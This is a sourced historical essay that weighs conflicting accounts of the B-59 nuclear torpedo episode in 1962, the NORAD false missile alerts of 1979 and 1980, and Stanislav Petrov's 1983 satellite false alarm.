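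That solution may be too neat. Orlov's account ends with the surfacing and contains no second order, while Ketov, as the Archive reports him, does not mention a first. Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts also appeared after Orlov had told his in public, so his may have influenced theirs. Komarov makes a similar complaint about a 2012 collection of memoirs by veterans of the operation, saying that they saw the battlefield only from their own "trenches" and wrote without documents.

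### What the American records can confirm

The logs of the *Beale* and the *Cony* record the practice charges and the surfacing of the submarine on the evening of 27 October. The *Cony*'s log also records, at 21:20, an exchange by flashing light in which the Americans asked the submarine's name and its crew answered "Korabl X", or "Ship X". So the two crews did signal to each other that night, as Ketov's version requires.

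Gary Slaughter, the *Cony*'s communications officer, recalled that a Neptune patrol aircraft flew over the submarine and dropped incendiary devices, which gave off blinding flashes, to light up the scene for its cameras. He said his captain then told him to signal an apology to the Russians. In Plokhy's account, this is the message Arkhipov saw from the tower. That identification fits well, although the log confirms only a conversation by lamp and not the apology.

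The gunfire is harder to establish. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells over twelve passes, and Leonenko remembered a noise so loud that nobody in the control room could talk. Drent thinks the story is not credible, because the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns and their crews did not report firing rockets. But Leonenko's version involves a Neptune, a larger, land-based patrol aircraft, so an argument about Trackers does not rule it out. Perhaps men who had just come up from the dark mistook the photographic flares for gunfire, though that would not explain tracer bullets. The logs and flight reports do match the Russian accounts of the low passes and bright lights.

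American records could not show what Savitsky ordered, because nobody on the American side knew the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

### Did three officers have to agree?

In the usual telling, according to Krulwich, all three senior officers aboard had to consent, and the story of Arkhipov's deciding vote depends on that rule. The press report from Havana attributed the story of the vote to Orlov, but his published recollections mention neither the rule nor a vote. Orlov recalls only that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov before surfacing, and does not report what either man advised.

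The best support for the rule comes from Savranskaya, who has spent years interviewing the veterans. In the news article on the Archive's website, she says two other officers would have had to confirm any launch order from Savitsky. Other sources describe a looser arrangement. Arms Control Wonk writes that B-59's three top officers "made a compact to vote" on using the torpedo in an extreme situation, which would be a private agreement. It adds that Plokhy does not confirm that they held a vote.

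In yet another account of the rules, Mozgovoi says a captain could fire a nuclear torpedo only on a direct order from the defense minister, as the Associated Press reported in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (Isachenkov, 2002). If that is correct, the three officers on B-59 could not have authorized a shot even unanimously. The two claims are compatible if the officers' job was to check an order from Moscow, but Savranskaya does not say so, and no such order had come on 27 October.

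Some of the confusion comes from Arkhipov's position on the boat. Krulwich calls him the flotilla's commander, but he was the brigade's chief of staff, equal in rank to Savitsky and not part of B-59's regular crew. Drent describes him as sharing command. A captain in trouble would naturally consult an officer in that position, whether or not a regulation required it, and forty years later people could easily mistake that habit for a formal rule. No published written order mentions three officers, so the claim is best treated as unproven.

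### What the orders allowed

In his talk, Arkhipov quoted point 8 of the captain's battle instructions, which let the captain use conventional weapons on an order from the Navy's commander-in-chief or "in case of an armed attack at the submarine." Savitsky had 21 conventional torpedoes, so if he had believed the gunfire was an attack, he could have fired on a destroyer without breaking this rule. Arkhipov did not quote any rule for the nuclear torpedo.

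The sources disagree about when the captains could use that weapon. Mozgovoi's veterans remembered that it required an order from the defense minister. The National Security Archive (2012) says the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, above or below the waterline. Huchthausen describes similar oral instructions, but in a conversation he imagined, and later in the same book a captain opens his secret orders and finds the stricter rule. Drent therefore trusts Mozgovoi.

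The difference between the two versions of the rules may not have mattered on 27 October. B-59 leaked in places because heat had damaged its seals, but none of the witnesses says that the Americans had put a hole in it. Savitsky also had no order from Moscow. Unless there was another instruction that nobody has revealed, he lacked permission to use the nuclear torpedo under either version. Mozgovoi evidently agreed, because he told the Associated Press that Savitsky was the only one of the four captains to consider unauthorized use.

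The torpedo had no blocking device to physically prevent its use, but a special officer sailed with each one. Huchthausen writes that aboard B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered the crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The special officer warned him that the nuclear torpedo could not be armed without permission from headquarters, then fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did."

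Huchthausen writes like a novelist, so the scene calls for some caution, but it suggests that a captain who wanted to use the weapon had to get past an officer who answered to someone else. B-59 had such an officer too. In Orlov's version, Savitsky summoned him, but Orlov does not say how the officer replied. Almost nobody mentions this officer, though he may have been as important a barrier as Arkhipov.

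According to Burr and Blanton, Orlov worried less about an unauthorized launch than about an accident caused by exhausted men and failing machinery. Joseph Bouchard, a US Navy captain who studied the naval side of the crisis, also thought an accidental torpedo launch was more likely than a deliberate one, and an officer's good judgment would have done little to prevent an accident.

### Did the order reach the torpedo crew?

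Ketov said Savitsky was stuck on the tower when he gave the order, and that Arkhipov stopped him before anyone could pass it on. Leonenko, who was inside the boat, remembered otherwise. Arms Control Wonk quotes him relaying the captain's command as "Prepare the equipment for firing!" Peace News adds that the crew readied the torpedo in tube 1, aimed it at the *Cony*, and closed the tube doors after Arkhipov intervened. In this version the doors must have been open, so the preparations were already partly complete.

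Leonenko is the better witness on this point because he was responsible for the torpedo launchers, while Ketov was many miles away. Ketov's claim may also reflect better on the Navy, since it would make the order only an outburst that nobody heard. Still, Leonenko was recalling a frightening night and could have confused two orders, and no document supports either man's account.

It is also unclear how much the crew had left to do. In the English translation of Orlov's account, Savitsky orders the officer to "assemble" the torpedo. Komarov says the crews had loaded the nuclear torpedoes into their tubes before leaving port, so the order probably meant only some final preparation of a weapon already in place. Nobody has said how long that would have taken.

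Every order that the witnesses report in any detail was to prepare the torpedo. The National Security Archive writes that Savitsky called for its "launch", but the command it then describes from Ketov's interview was to prepare it. Arkhipov therefore helped to stop a step toward firing, and he did it by talking to a colleague who was free to ignore him. His intervention counts as a refusal, though a less formal one than a veto.

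### How firm the story is, and what would settle it

B-59 certainly carried a nuclear torpedo, and American ships and aircraft certainly pursued it until it surfaced on 27 October. Savitsky probably ordered the crew to ready the weapon at least once. Three men who were aboard said so, and so eventually did Ketov, whose fellow commanders had tried for decades to suppress the story. Arkhipov very likely helped to calm Savitsky, although the only man who saw it from the tower never claimed the credit. The evidence for the second order and the open tube doors is much weaker, and the evidence for the deciding vote is weaker still.

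The Russian records of Operation Kama, the code name for the submarines' voyage, were still closed in 2022. B-59's logbook might show when Savitsky called the crew to battle stations and whether anyone opened the torpedo tubes. The radio log would show whether he had received the American surfacing signals before he first heard explosions. The captains' sealed instructions would show who could authorize the use of the nuclear torpedo, and whether three officers had any part in that decision. A report by the officer who guarded the torpedo, if he wrote one, might be the most useful record, because he had no need to protect Savitsky and would have had to account for the weapon when he returned.

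## The false alerts at NORAD, November 1979 and June 1980

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are much better documented than the argument aboard B-59. Officials at NORAD, the Pentagon and the White House wrote about them within days or weeks, and historians have since obtained many of the papers. But most of the writers were responsible for the warning system, and several were trying to reassure President Carter. Their accounts also conflict on times, numbers and what each command did.

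### How a test became a warning

UPI (2019) gives the popular account of the false alarm of 9 November 1979. At three in the morning, analysts at NORAD saw a warning on their monitors that the Soviet Union had fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at the United States, and alarms sounded at several defense sites. The usual explanation is that someone had put a training tape into the wrong computer.

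The cause of the November 1979 alert is less clear than the tape story suggests. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was running software that simulated a Soviet attack to test its 427M computers, which processed the warning data, and the simulation passed into the live display. A review board spent four months trying to find out how, but nobody ever did. NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, admitted in a letter published by the Archive that even the final test, in February 1980, had not reproduced the failure. He could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

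Once the scenario was on NORAD's display, the rest of the system worked as designed and automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that the pattern was unmistakably an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. More than one post was receiving the warning, so it did not look like a local glitch.

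Officers discovered the error because the sensors had detected no attack. Harold Brown described the discovery to Carter in the memo that Odom forwarded that November. NORAD's operators could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. Within a minute, though, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw inconsistencies, because they also received data straight from the sensors, and NORAD's own staff began to notice them at about the same time. The display showed launches that the infrared satellites had not detected and more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, while the radars were tracking none. PBS adds that the officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radars around the country. The absence of detections was convincing because the satellites and radars were working normally; a broken sensor would also have detected nothing.

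The Pentagon's deputy director for operations had meanwhile called a threat assessment conference. Brown wrote that its members judged the warning spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm, and that they saw no need for a missile attack conference, which would have brought in Carter. Their decision not to call the president, despite a screen full of missiles, was the nearest thing to a refusal in the episode. Nothing in the papers suggests that anyone proposed launching a weapon.

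### Six minutes or eight?

In 2020 the National Security Archive reported that eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the warning screens, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". This is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, according to which the alarm should already have been over.

NORAD's officers gave a different account at the time. Senator Gary Hart visited the command after the alarm and asked why nobody had told the president or the defense secretary. According to the National Security Archive, the briefers replied that NORAD officials had seen "a very high probability" almost from the outset that the warning was false. They had an obvious motive to tell a senator this, as Brown did to tell Carter that the system had worked.

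The two versions may count from different moments, Brown's from the first alarm and the Archive's from the first missiles on the screens. If NORAD's staff watched the display for several minutes before they raised the alarm, they could have believed in the attack until the conference corrected them. That would mean Brown left the worst part out of his memo. Alternatively, someone at NORAD may have reported an attack after officers at the other posts had dismissed it. NORAD is much less likely to have persuaded the other posts, because a missile attack conference would have followed, and Hart and Goldwater found that none had ever met.

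Brown's figure of six minutes is therefore best treated as an official estimate. The difference, though small, matters because Carter's advisers had told him to expect little more than five minutes of warning if the missiles came from submarines.

Bruce Blair claimed that officers lost their jobs for taking too long to reach a verdict. If so, their successors may have learned that speed mattered more than accuracy. Neither Brown's memo nor Hartinger's letter mentions any dismissals, and Brown told Carter that people at every level had acted responsibly and with good judgment. These omissions do not refute Blair, since a commander could have moved a few officers without telling the president. But the claim remains unconfirmed without a document or a named officer.

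### Which forces went on alert in 1979

NORAD alerted its interceptors and immediately launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP), an aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington without the president or the defense secretary.

Brown admitted both launches to Carter and said that officials were reviewing the procedures behind them. But he insisted that SAC had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. He suggested telling Congress and the press that the incident was "completely contained within the command and control community", although the alarm had put ten fighters in the air.

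Kimball (2019), by contrast, writes that American "bomber and missile forces went on full alert" that day. Brown is the more reliable source because he wrote within two weeks of the event, in a top-secret memo to a president who could have checked, and had already admitted two embarrassing launches. SAC did send its bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980, and according to the National Security Archive, the *New York Times* reported that month that missile crews had also gone to a higher state of alert. Later writers may have misdated those details to 1979.

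The State Department's account was less careful than Brown's. In late November the department told NATO allies that an earlier alert had caused the fighter launches, but Scott Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained about the false alert in a message that the Soviet ambassador delivered to Carter on 14 November. In the part that the Office of the Historian prints, Brezhnev called the alert "fraught with a tremendous danger" and raised the reports that neither Carter nor the defense secretary had heard about it. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) records that defense officials had told reporters the alert was too minor to justify notifying anyone at the top. This seems to have worried Moscow more than the error itself.

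The American reply took three weeks and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had reason to worry. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' "complacency" in handling them disturbed him.

### More test data, March 1980

Brown had told Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data reached the warning system as real data twice more within four months. On 5 March, staff were running a simulation at a PAVE PAWS radar that was not yet in service when the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during a satellite test, an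 operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position after a mistaken instruction from the United States.

Neither error did any harm. NORAD held a missile display conference each time, and no forces reacted. The organizers of the satellite test had told all users 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights in the command centre and kept a telephone line open throughout, so everyone knew at once what had gone wrong. The officers judged correctly on 6 March partly because they had been warned what they might see.

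William Perry, then undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, sent a colleague to NORAD straight away to look for further corrections. Test data went out as real on 6 March, eight days before Hartinger promised the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The alarm of 3 June was unrelated to testing. Podvig reconstructs it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* from official accounts that disagree in places. He takes the hour from Hart and Goldwater and most of the minute-by-minute timing from Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a chronology that a NORAD officer compiled seven weeks later.

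| Washington time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 a.m. | Pentagon: missiles marked as no threat, for a few seconds | Took no action |
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later | SAC officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
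| 2:28 | | NORAD reported all clear |
| 2:29 | SAC: display cleared at about this time | SAC's commander had the crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | No new step on record |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Shortly afterwards, 220 ICBMs that had supposedly landed already | The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
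| 2:49 | | The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD gave a formal "no" |
| 2:57 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert, 33 minutes after the first false missile |

Only Hart and Goldwater mention the telephone call at 2:25. If they are right, SAC's controller sent the crews to their aircraft after NORAD had said there was no attack. He may not have believed the display when he did so. In his memo to Carter of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown explained that SAC took this step "even when the data is known to be ambiguous".

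Six days later, Brown (1980) gave the reason in *False Missile Alerts*. SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air around the clock but now kept them all on the ground. He argued that the force therefore had to raise its readiness on any warning, however unlikely that warning later turned out to be. He added that crews often practised starting their engines, and that doing so was not even the beginning of a retaliatory attack.

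The later displays should have made the officers more doubtful. At 2:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars, but no matching data had come from the satellites, which should have detected the launches first. About ten minutes later a screen showed 220 ICBMs as having already hit their targets, though no ICBM could have arrived from the Soviet Union in that time. Brown wrote that the boards showing the computer's output would also have shown the sensors' own readings, and that the absence of those readings made the duty officers suspect a false alarm from the beginning.

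It is harder to explain why the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a higher level at 2:49. By Brown's account, the officer then asked for an assessment from NORAD, which had given one nine minutes earlier. Podvig assumes that the displays were still showing something during those minutes. But Budura's chronology appears to put the last false indications at 2:43 and to record that NORAD turned off some of its output soon afterwards. If so, the higher-level call began six minutes after the last false indications.

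Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because procedure called for that during a threat assessment conference. The aircraft stayed up for several hours, according to a command history summarized by the National Security Archive, although NORAD had judged the warning false before the plane took off. At 2:53 the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles.

The crew of NEACP at Andrews automatically began preparing for an emergency launch. According to a Pentagon fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, they taxied into position for takeoff. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's consoles, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. Podvig places the order at about 2:29, when SAC's display cleared. It may have come later, because the fact sheet refers to the Pentagon's own consoles, which first showed submarine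 missiles at 2:37.

The watch officer stopped a step that had already begun under the procedure. In November, the same step had ended with the aircraft taking off. It was a protective measure, not a move toward a strike, and the same is true of the shutdown of the bomber engines. Nobody refused to launch a nuclear weapon that night, because nobody had been asked to.

### Why NORAD's denials did not end the alarm

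By Podvig's count, NORAD denied four times in half an hour that an attack was under way. The fault lay in a small computer that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD's own display received its data by a different route, so the false missiles never appeared on it. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no way at the time to check what it was transmitting to the other posts. Its officers could truthfully report that they had detected nothing, but they could not explain the 200 missiles on SAC's display.

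In November 1979 the false attack appeared on NORAD's own display. In June 1980 it appeared only on screens elsewhere, so NORAD's officers could more easily deny that an attack was under way, but their denial was less useful to the officers who were seeing one.

NORAD constantly sent messages to check its lines, and the faulty chip was turning zeros in them into twos. A field reading 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors appeared in random fields and at random command posts, so SAC and the Pentagon saw different apparent attacks at different times. If the line checks had not used the same format as real attack reports, the chip's errors would probably have looked like a bad line.

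The chip explanation is good but incomplete. Podvig points out that a chip that inserted twos does not account for the 9,000 missiles on one display in May or the 6 on another on 6 June. Engineers at Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was the cause, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that line.

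### The alerts of 28 May and 6 June

The fault had first appeared on 28 May. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and at about the same time the backup command post in Maryland showed 9,000. The officers there took no alert action, probably because the numbers vanished before they could respond, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD went back to the same computer configuration to try to reproduce the error. It also installed a program meant to catch false messages. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the program failed to catch it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's 6 missiles and the Maryland post's 2,020. Brown reported the recurrence to Carter the next day but did not mention that NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error.

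The Pentagon handled this alarm much better. Its duty officer called a missile display conference after two minutes, NORAD formally rejected the warning ninety seconds later, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false missile appeared. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in the White House note *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the alarm had not escalated to a threat assessment conference and that the airborne command post (NEACP) had not moved.

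SAC, however, sent its crews to their aircraft again. Since 3 June the command centres had kept a secure telephone line open so that officers could overrule a false display at once, but SAC's controller still sounded the alarm within two minutes. False numbers kept appearing for ten minutes after the conference ended, and SAC cancelled its alert three minutes after they stopped.

Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's response as prudent, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. That is a fair argument for the first two minutes. It is a poor one for the next fifteen, when NORAD had already said no and everyone knew that the equipment was producing errors. (Brown had a different worry, that repeated false alarms would one day lead officers to ignore a real one.)

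Some officials understated how long both alarms lasted. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that each had lasted about three minutes. Brown estimated that the officers took about that long to recognize the data as false, but SAC's alerts lasted 33 minutes and 17 minutes. Bartholomew argued more convincingly that there was no serious risk of the errors alone causing a launch, because the computer, which he compared to a burglar alarm, played no direct part in a decision to retaliate.

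### The fixes

In November 1979 Brown found "considerable reassurance" in the way the system worked. In the Department of Defense memo of 7 June 1980, he wrote that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the situation was "very serious". He still trusted the people involved, and he wanted the repairs to go ahead with "a minimum of publicity".

NORAD and the Pentagon made or began these changes in 1980:

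- NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, at the cost of some displays that its officers used for assessing an attack in detail.
- Engineers gave the line checks a new format with no field for numbers of missiles.
- NORAD's command post got a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.
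- Programmers added a cyclic redundancy check, a calculation that can reveal whether a message has changed on its way.
- SAC was no longer to change its posture until NORAD had stated its confidence in the warning or SAC had received supporting data directly from the sensors.
- NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was under attack before other commands took anything beyond basic precautions.
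- NORAD built a test centre outside its mountain headquarters, so that simulations would no longer run on the live system.

The test centre cost $16 million, according to Gizmodo, and began work in September 1980. Officials had refused NORAD a separate test computer before the November alarm, but afterwards they gave the necessary approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

Technicians also checked more than 400 circuits by hand and found wiring errors in the system, which had come into service only the year before.

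The new alarm and the separate message format dealt with the June fault. The two rules about confirmation would also slow the response to other kinds of malfunction. It is less clear what the Pentagon told the commands that had reacted after NORAD's denials. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo of 14 June, describes a conference call in which a senior general explained the new procedures to Pacific Command, SAC and others. Reviewers blacked out the instructions in the version released in January 2025.

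Hart and Goldwater also thought the warning system's organization needed to change. Three Air Force commands jointly managed the system and a fourth developed its equipment, although the senators found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. They advised keeping the officers who judged whether an attack was under way separate from those who would respond to it. What happened on the night of 3 June supports this advice, since SAC had bombers to protect and reacted within two minutes, while NORAD, which had no bombers, kept saying that there was no attack.

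Odom did not trust the military to investigate itself. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, perhaps under the former defense secretary James Schlesinger, whose appointment would also keep a critic of the administration quiet over the summer. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that a president could respond "at a time of our choosing". A false alarm would then matter much less, because nobody would have to decide in the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning allowed.

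### When did Odom wake Brzezinski?

The date usually given for the most famous story from these alarms may be wrong. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later headed the CIA, published the story in 1996 as Brzezinski had told it to him, and the National Security Archive quotes his version. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that no other sensors had picked up an attack.

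Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the call came in November 1979, the date the Archive gave in 2012. Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980.

The missile counts support Kimball's account. The display in November showed 1,400 missiles. In June a chip was putting twos in place of some zeros, and the screens showed 200, 220 and 2,020. A report of 2,200 looks very much like another error from that chip, and "some 250" could easily be a misremembered 200 or 220. The hour also fits, because the June alarm lasted from 2:25 to 2:58 a.m. SAC's crews were starting their engines that night, whereas Brown denied that SAC had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft in November. Odom was also on the line, and the National Security Archive quotes his comment on the June conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

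That comment can also count against the story. Podvig mentions a note from Odom to Brzezinski about the June alarm. If the comment comes from that note, Odom was telling Brzezinski about the conference as though it were news, which would be strange if Odom had already telephoned him three times during it. Brzezinski's memo to Carter, *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), does not support the story either. In it, he passed on what the Pentagon knew about the computers and answered a question from Carter, but did not mention a call in the night.

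Other alarms fit less well. Odom got a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the subject of the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). But that warning concerned a single missile, and by Odom's account the duty officers never brought Brzezinski in. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference over the Soviet training launches of March 1980 began at 9:32 in the evening. The alarm of 6 June came in the afternoon.

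Most likely, the call took place on 3 June 1980, and Brzezinski or Gates later added to the story the detail of the tapes from the better-known November alarm. The evidence for any call is second-hand. If the call came in June, the defense officials who told reporters in November 1979 that nobody had notified the top of the government may have been telling the truth.

The June date also makes the scene less dangerous than it sounds. Odom probably joined when the threat assessment conference began at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false, and by then the command posts did not believe it either. Brzezinski may have thought he was a minute away from telling Carter to retaliate. If he had called, Carter could have ordered a strike on his own authority. But if Carter had first conferred with the commanders, as the conference system was designed for him to do, he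 would probably have heard that there was no attack.

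## Stanislav Petrov and the satellite alarm of September 1983

Most of the story of the satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 comes from the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. Hardly any Soviet documents about it are public, whereas the American false alarms are recorded in memos, a chronology and a Senate report. Petrov kept silent for about ten years and then talked to many journalists. David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* interviewed him and used other material to reconstruct the night in a book, *The Dead Hand*, which many later accounts follow.

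### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov, then 44, was an engineer in the Soviet Air Defense Forces. He had helped design and install the command centre where he was on duty, according to *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017). The centre received signals from Oko (Russian for "eye"), the satellite system that watched for American missile launches.

Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, summarizes Hoffman's reconstruction. The first few hours of Petrov's 12-hour shift were quiet. Shortly after midnight a siren blared, a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters, and the computer reported with "high reliability" that the United States had fired a missile. (Korducki has the shift starting on the evening of the 26th. It must have been the 25th, since the alarm came just after midnight on the 26th.)

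Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) quotes a report in which a red button in front of Petrov pulsed with the word "Start". The button was probably repeating the warning on the wall rather than telling him to fire, because *start* is also the ordinary Russian word for a rocket's lift-off. CBS News wrongly reported in 2004 that Petrov had less than 20 minutes to decide whether to launch missiles in retaliation. He had no missiles to launch, and his job was only to evaluate the satellite data and report.

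Petrov remembered about 15 seconds of shock. In BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that a second launch appeared a minute after the first, then a third, fourth and fifth, and that the warning then changed from "launch" to "missile strike". He told the Associated Press, in an interview published in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), that his team was staring at him, confused and close to panic. Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) adds that another officer shouted at Petrov to stay calm and do his job.

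No rule limited how long Petrov could think before reporting, but he knew that every second he took left the leadership less time to decide. Douglas Mattern, whose peace group later gave Petrov an award, puts the interval at five minutes in Scoop's *Five Minutes to Save the World*. Petrov then telephoned to report that the system was malfunctioning. He had noticed that there were very few missiles and that nobody else could see them, but he still put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50.

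Petrov trusted the ground radars more than the satellites, but the radars could detect a missile from the United States only well after launch, so they could not immediately confirm or rule out an attack. He told the BBC that he felt relief 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. Mattern gives the wait as 15 to 20 minutes. Five minutes of thinking and 23 of waiting add up to nearly the 30-minute flight time of an ICBM, while Mattern's shorter figure may be the time by which the radars should have detected something. Nobody has published a log that could be used to check these times.

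### Petrov did report the alarm

Many writers say that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. Sweeney writes that he decided not to notify them. RFE/RL says he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command but didn't. The BBC's reporter makes the same claim near the start of the article, but later writes that Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters.

The mistake may come from Petrov's remark to the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his report up the chain. He seems to have meant a report confirming the attack. He told the Associated Press that he did report to his commander, but to say that the system was giving false information. In an earlier BBC interview, which the tribute site Bright Star Sound quotes, he described how hard it was "to lift the receiver and say it was just a false alarm".

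The accounts disagree about who answered Petrov's call. It was headquarters in one BBC interview, his commander in the AP's version and a "Kremlin liaison" in Mattern's. Podvig says Petrov called the next command centre up the chain, which fits Soviet procedure best. A direct call to the Kremlin would have skipped every level that was supposed to assess the warning.

Petrov could not have hidden the alarm by staying silent, since by Podvig's account the computer reported it to his superiors automatically, especially once it had counted more than one missile. They would therefore have received both a computer warning of a missile attack and a telephone call from Petrov, the officer in charge of the computer, telling them not to believe it. Podvig's wording leaves open whether the computer also reported the first launch automatically before it counted a second. If it did not, Petrov might have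 been able to delay the news, but only until the next launches appeared a minute or so later.

Petrov refused to endorse the warning. That was arguably harder than saying nothing, because he had to take responsibility for a judgment that he thought had no better than an even chance of being right. It is less clear that he disobeyed anyone. The BBC's reporter calls his conduct "a dereliction of duty", and Petrov said the protocol required a decision based on the computer's output. But he also said the decision belonged to the duty officer. An officer whose job is to evaluate a warning must be allowed to reject it sometimes, even if his instructions made that very difficult.

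### Sunlight on the clouds

Shuster reports that, after a six-month investigation, Petrov and his colleagues found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for American missile launches. It was after midnight near Moscow but still afternoon over the American missile fields, and the Sun, the clouds and a satellite had lined up so that the reflection struck the sensor. Petrov compared it to a child playing with a vanity mirror and accidentally flashing it into the system's eye. RFE/RL adds that a computer program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

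This explains how a false alarm could look so reliable. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and the reflection passed them all. If every check relied on the same satellite data, as seems likely, a reflection that passed one had a good chance of passing the rest. The radars were a better check because sunlight reflected off a cloud over the United States would not appear on a radar screen in the Soviet Union. Solar noise could still set off false radar warnings, as it had at two Soviet sites the previous December.

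### Would the Soviet Union have launched?

Shuster writes that if Petrov had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have retaliated while the American missiles were still in the air. Podvig thinks this is wrong and told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button."

Podvig's main argument is that the Soviet forces were built for a second strike. In the 1980s they were only beginning to move toward launch under attack, which in Soviet plans also had to wait for the first explosions. In his view, the most radical step that could have followed from a satellite alarm was the preliminary command, which launched nothing. Even that would have required the command centres above Petrov to make the same mistake as the computer.

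Forden, Podvig and Postol credited "Colonel Petrov's good judgment" in the subtitle of *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), and Podvig still thinks it took courage for Petrov to contradict the computer.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who specialized in strategic nuclear forces, also plays down Petrov's decision. He told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. That implies they might have fired before any warhead landed, which Podvig denies. The disagreement matters for understanding Soviet strategy but makes little difference to Petrov's case. No missiles were coming, so the radars would have found nothing and no warheads would have exploded. On either account, a mistaken report from Petrov would not have been enough to cause a launch.

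The satellite warning would have been enough to trigger a retaliatory strike only if Soviet leaders were prepared to fire on satellite data alone, and Bruce Blair believed they were. He told *Dateline NBC* in 2000 that leaders who heard an attack had begun and had a couple of minutes to decide "would make a decision to retaliate". He called the incident the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war. According to Bright Star Sound, Blair thought the whole Soviet system, and not just its leader, Yuri Andropov, was "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it".

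The first half of that claim has good support. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and NATO was preparing the Able Archer exercise for November. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective from 1981 was "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war". Other documents in the collection show that senior people in the Politburo, the armed forces and the intelligence services feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983.

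The second half is harder to support. Frightened leaders may want to retaliate quickly, but they may also want to be very sure before they start a war that will kill them. The documents show what the leaders feared, not what they had ordered the missile forces to do. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov, described a different danger, that the leadership might attack first. Podvig's argument about retaliation does not rule that out, since a pre-emptive strike would not wait for explosions. But Kalugin was talking about the mood in the Kremlin and did not claim that one satellite alarm would have led to such a decision.

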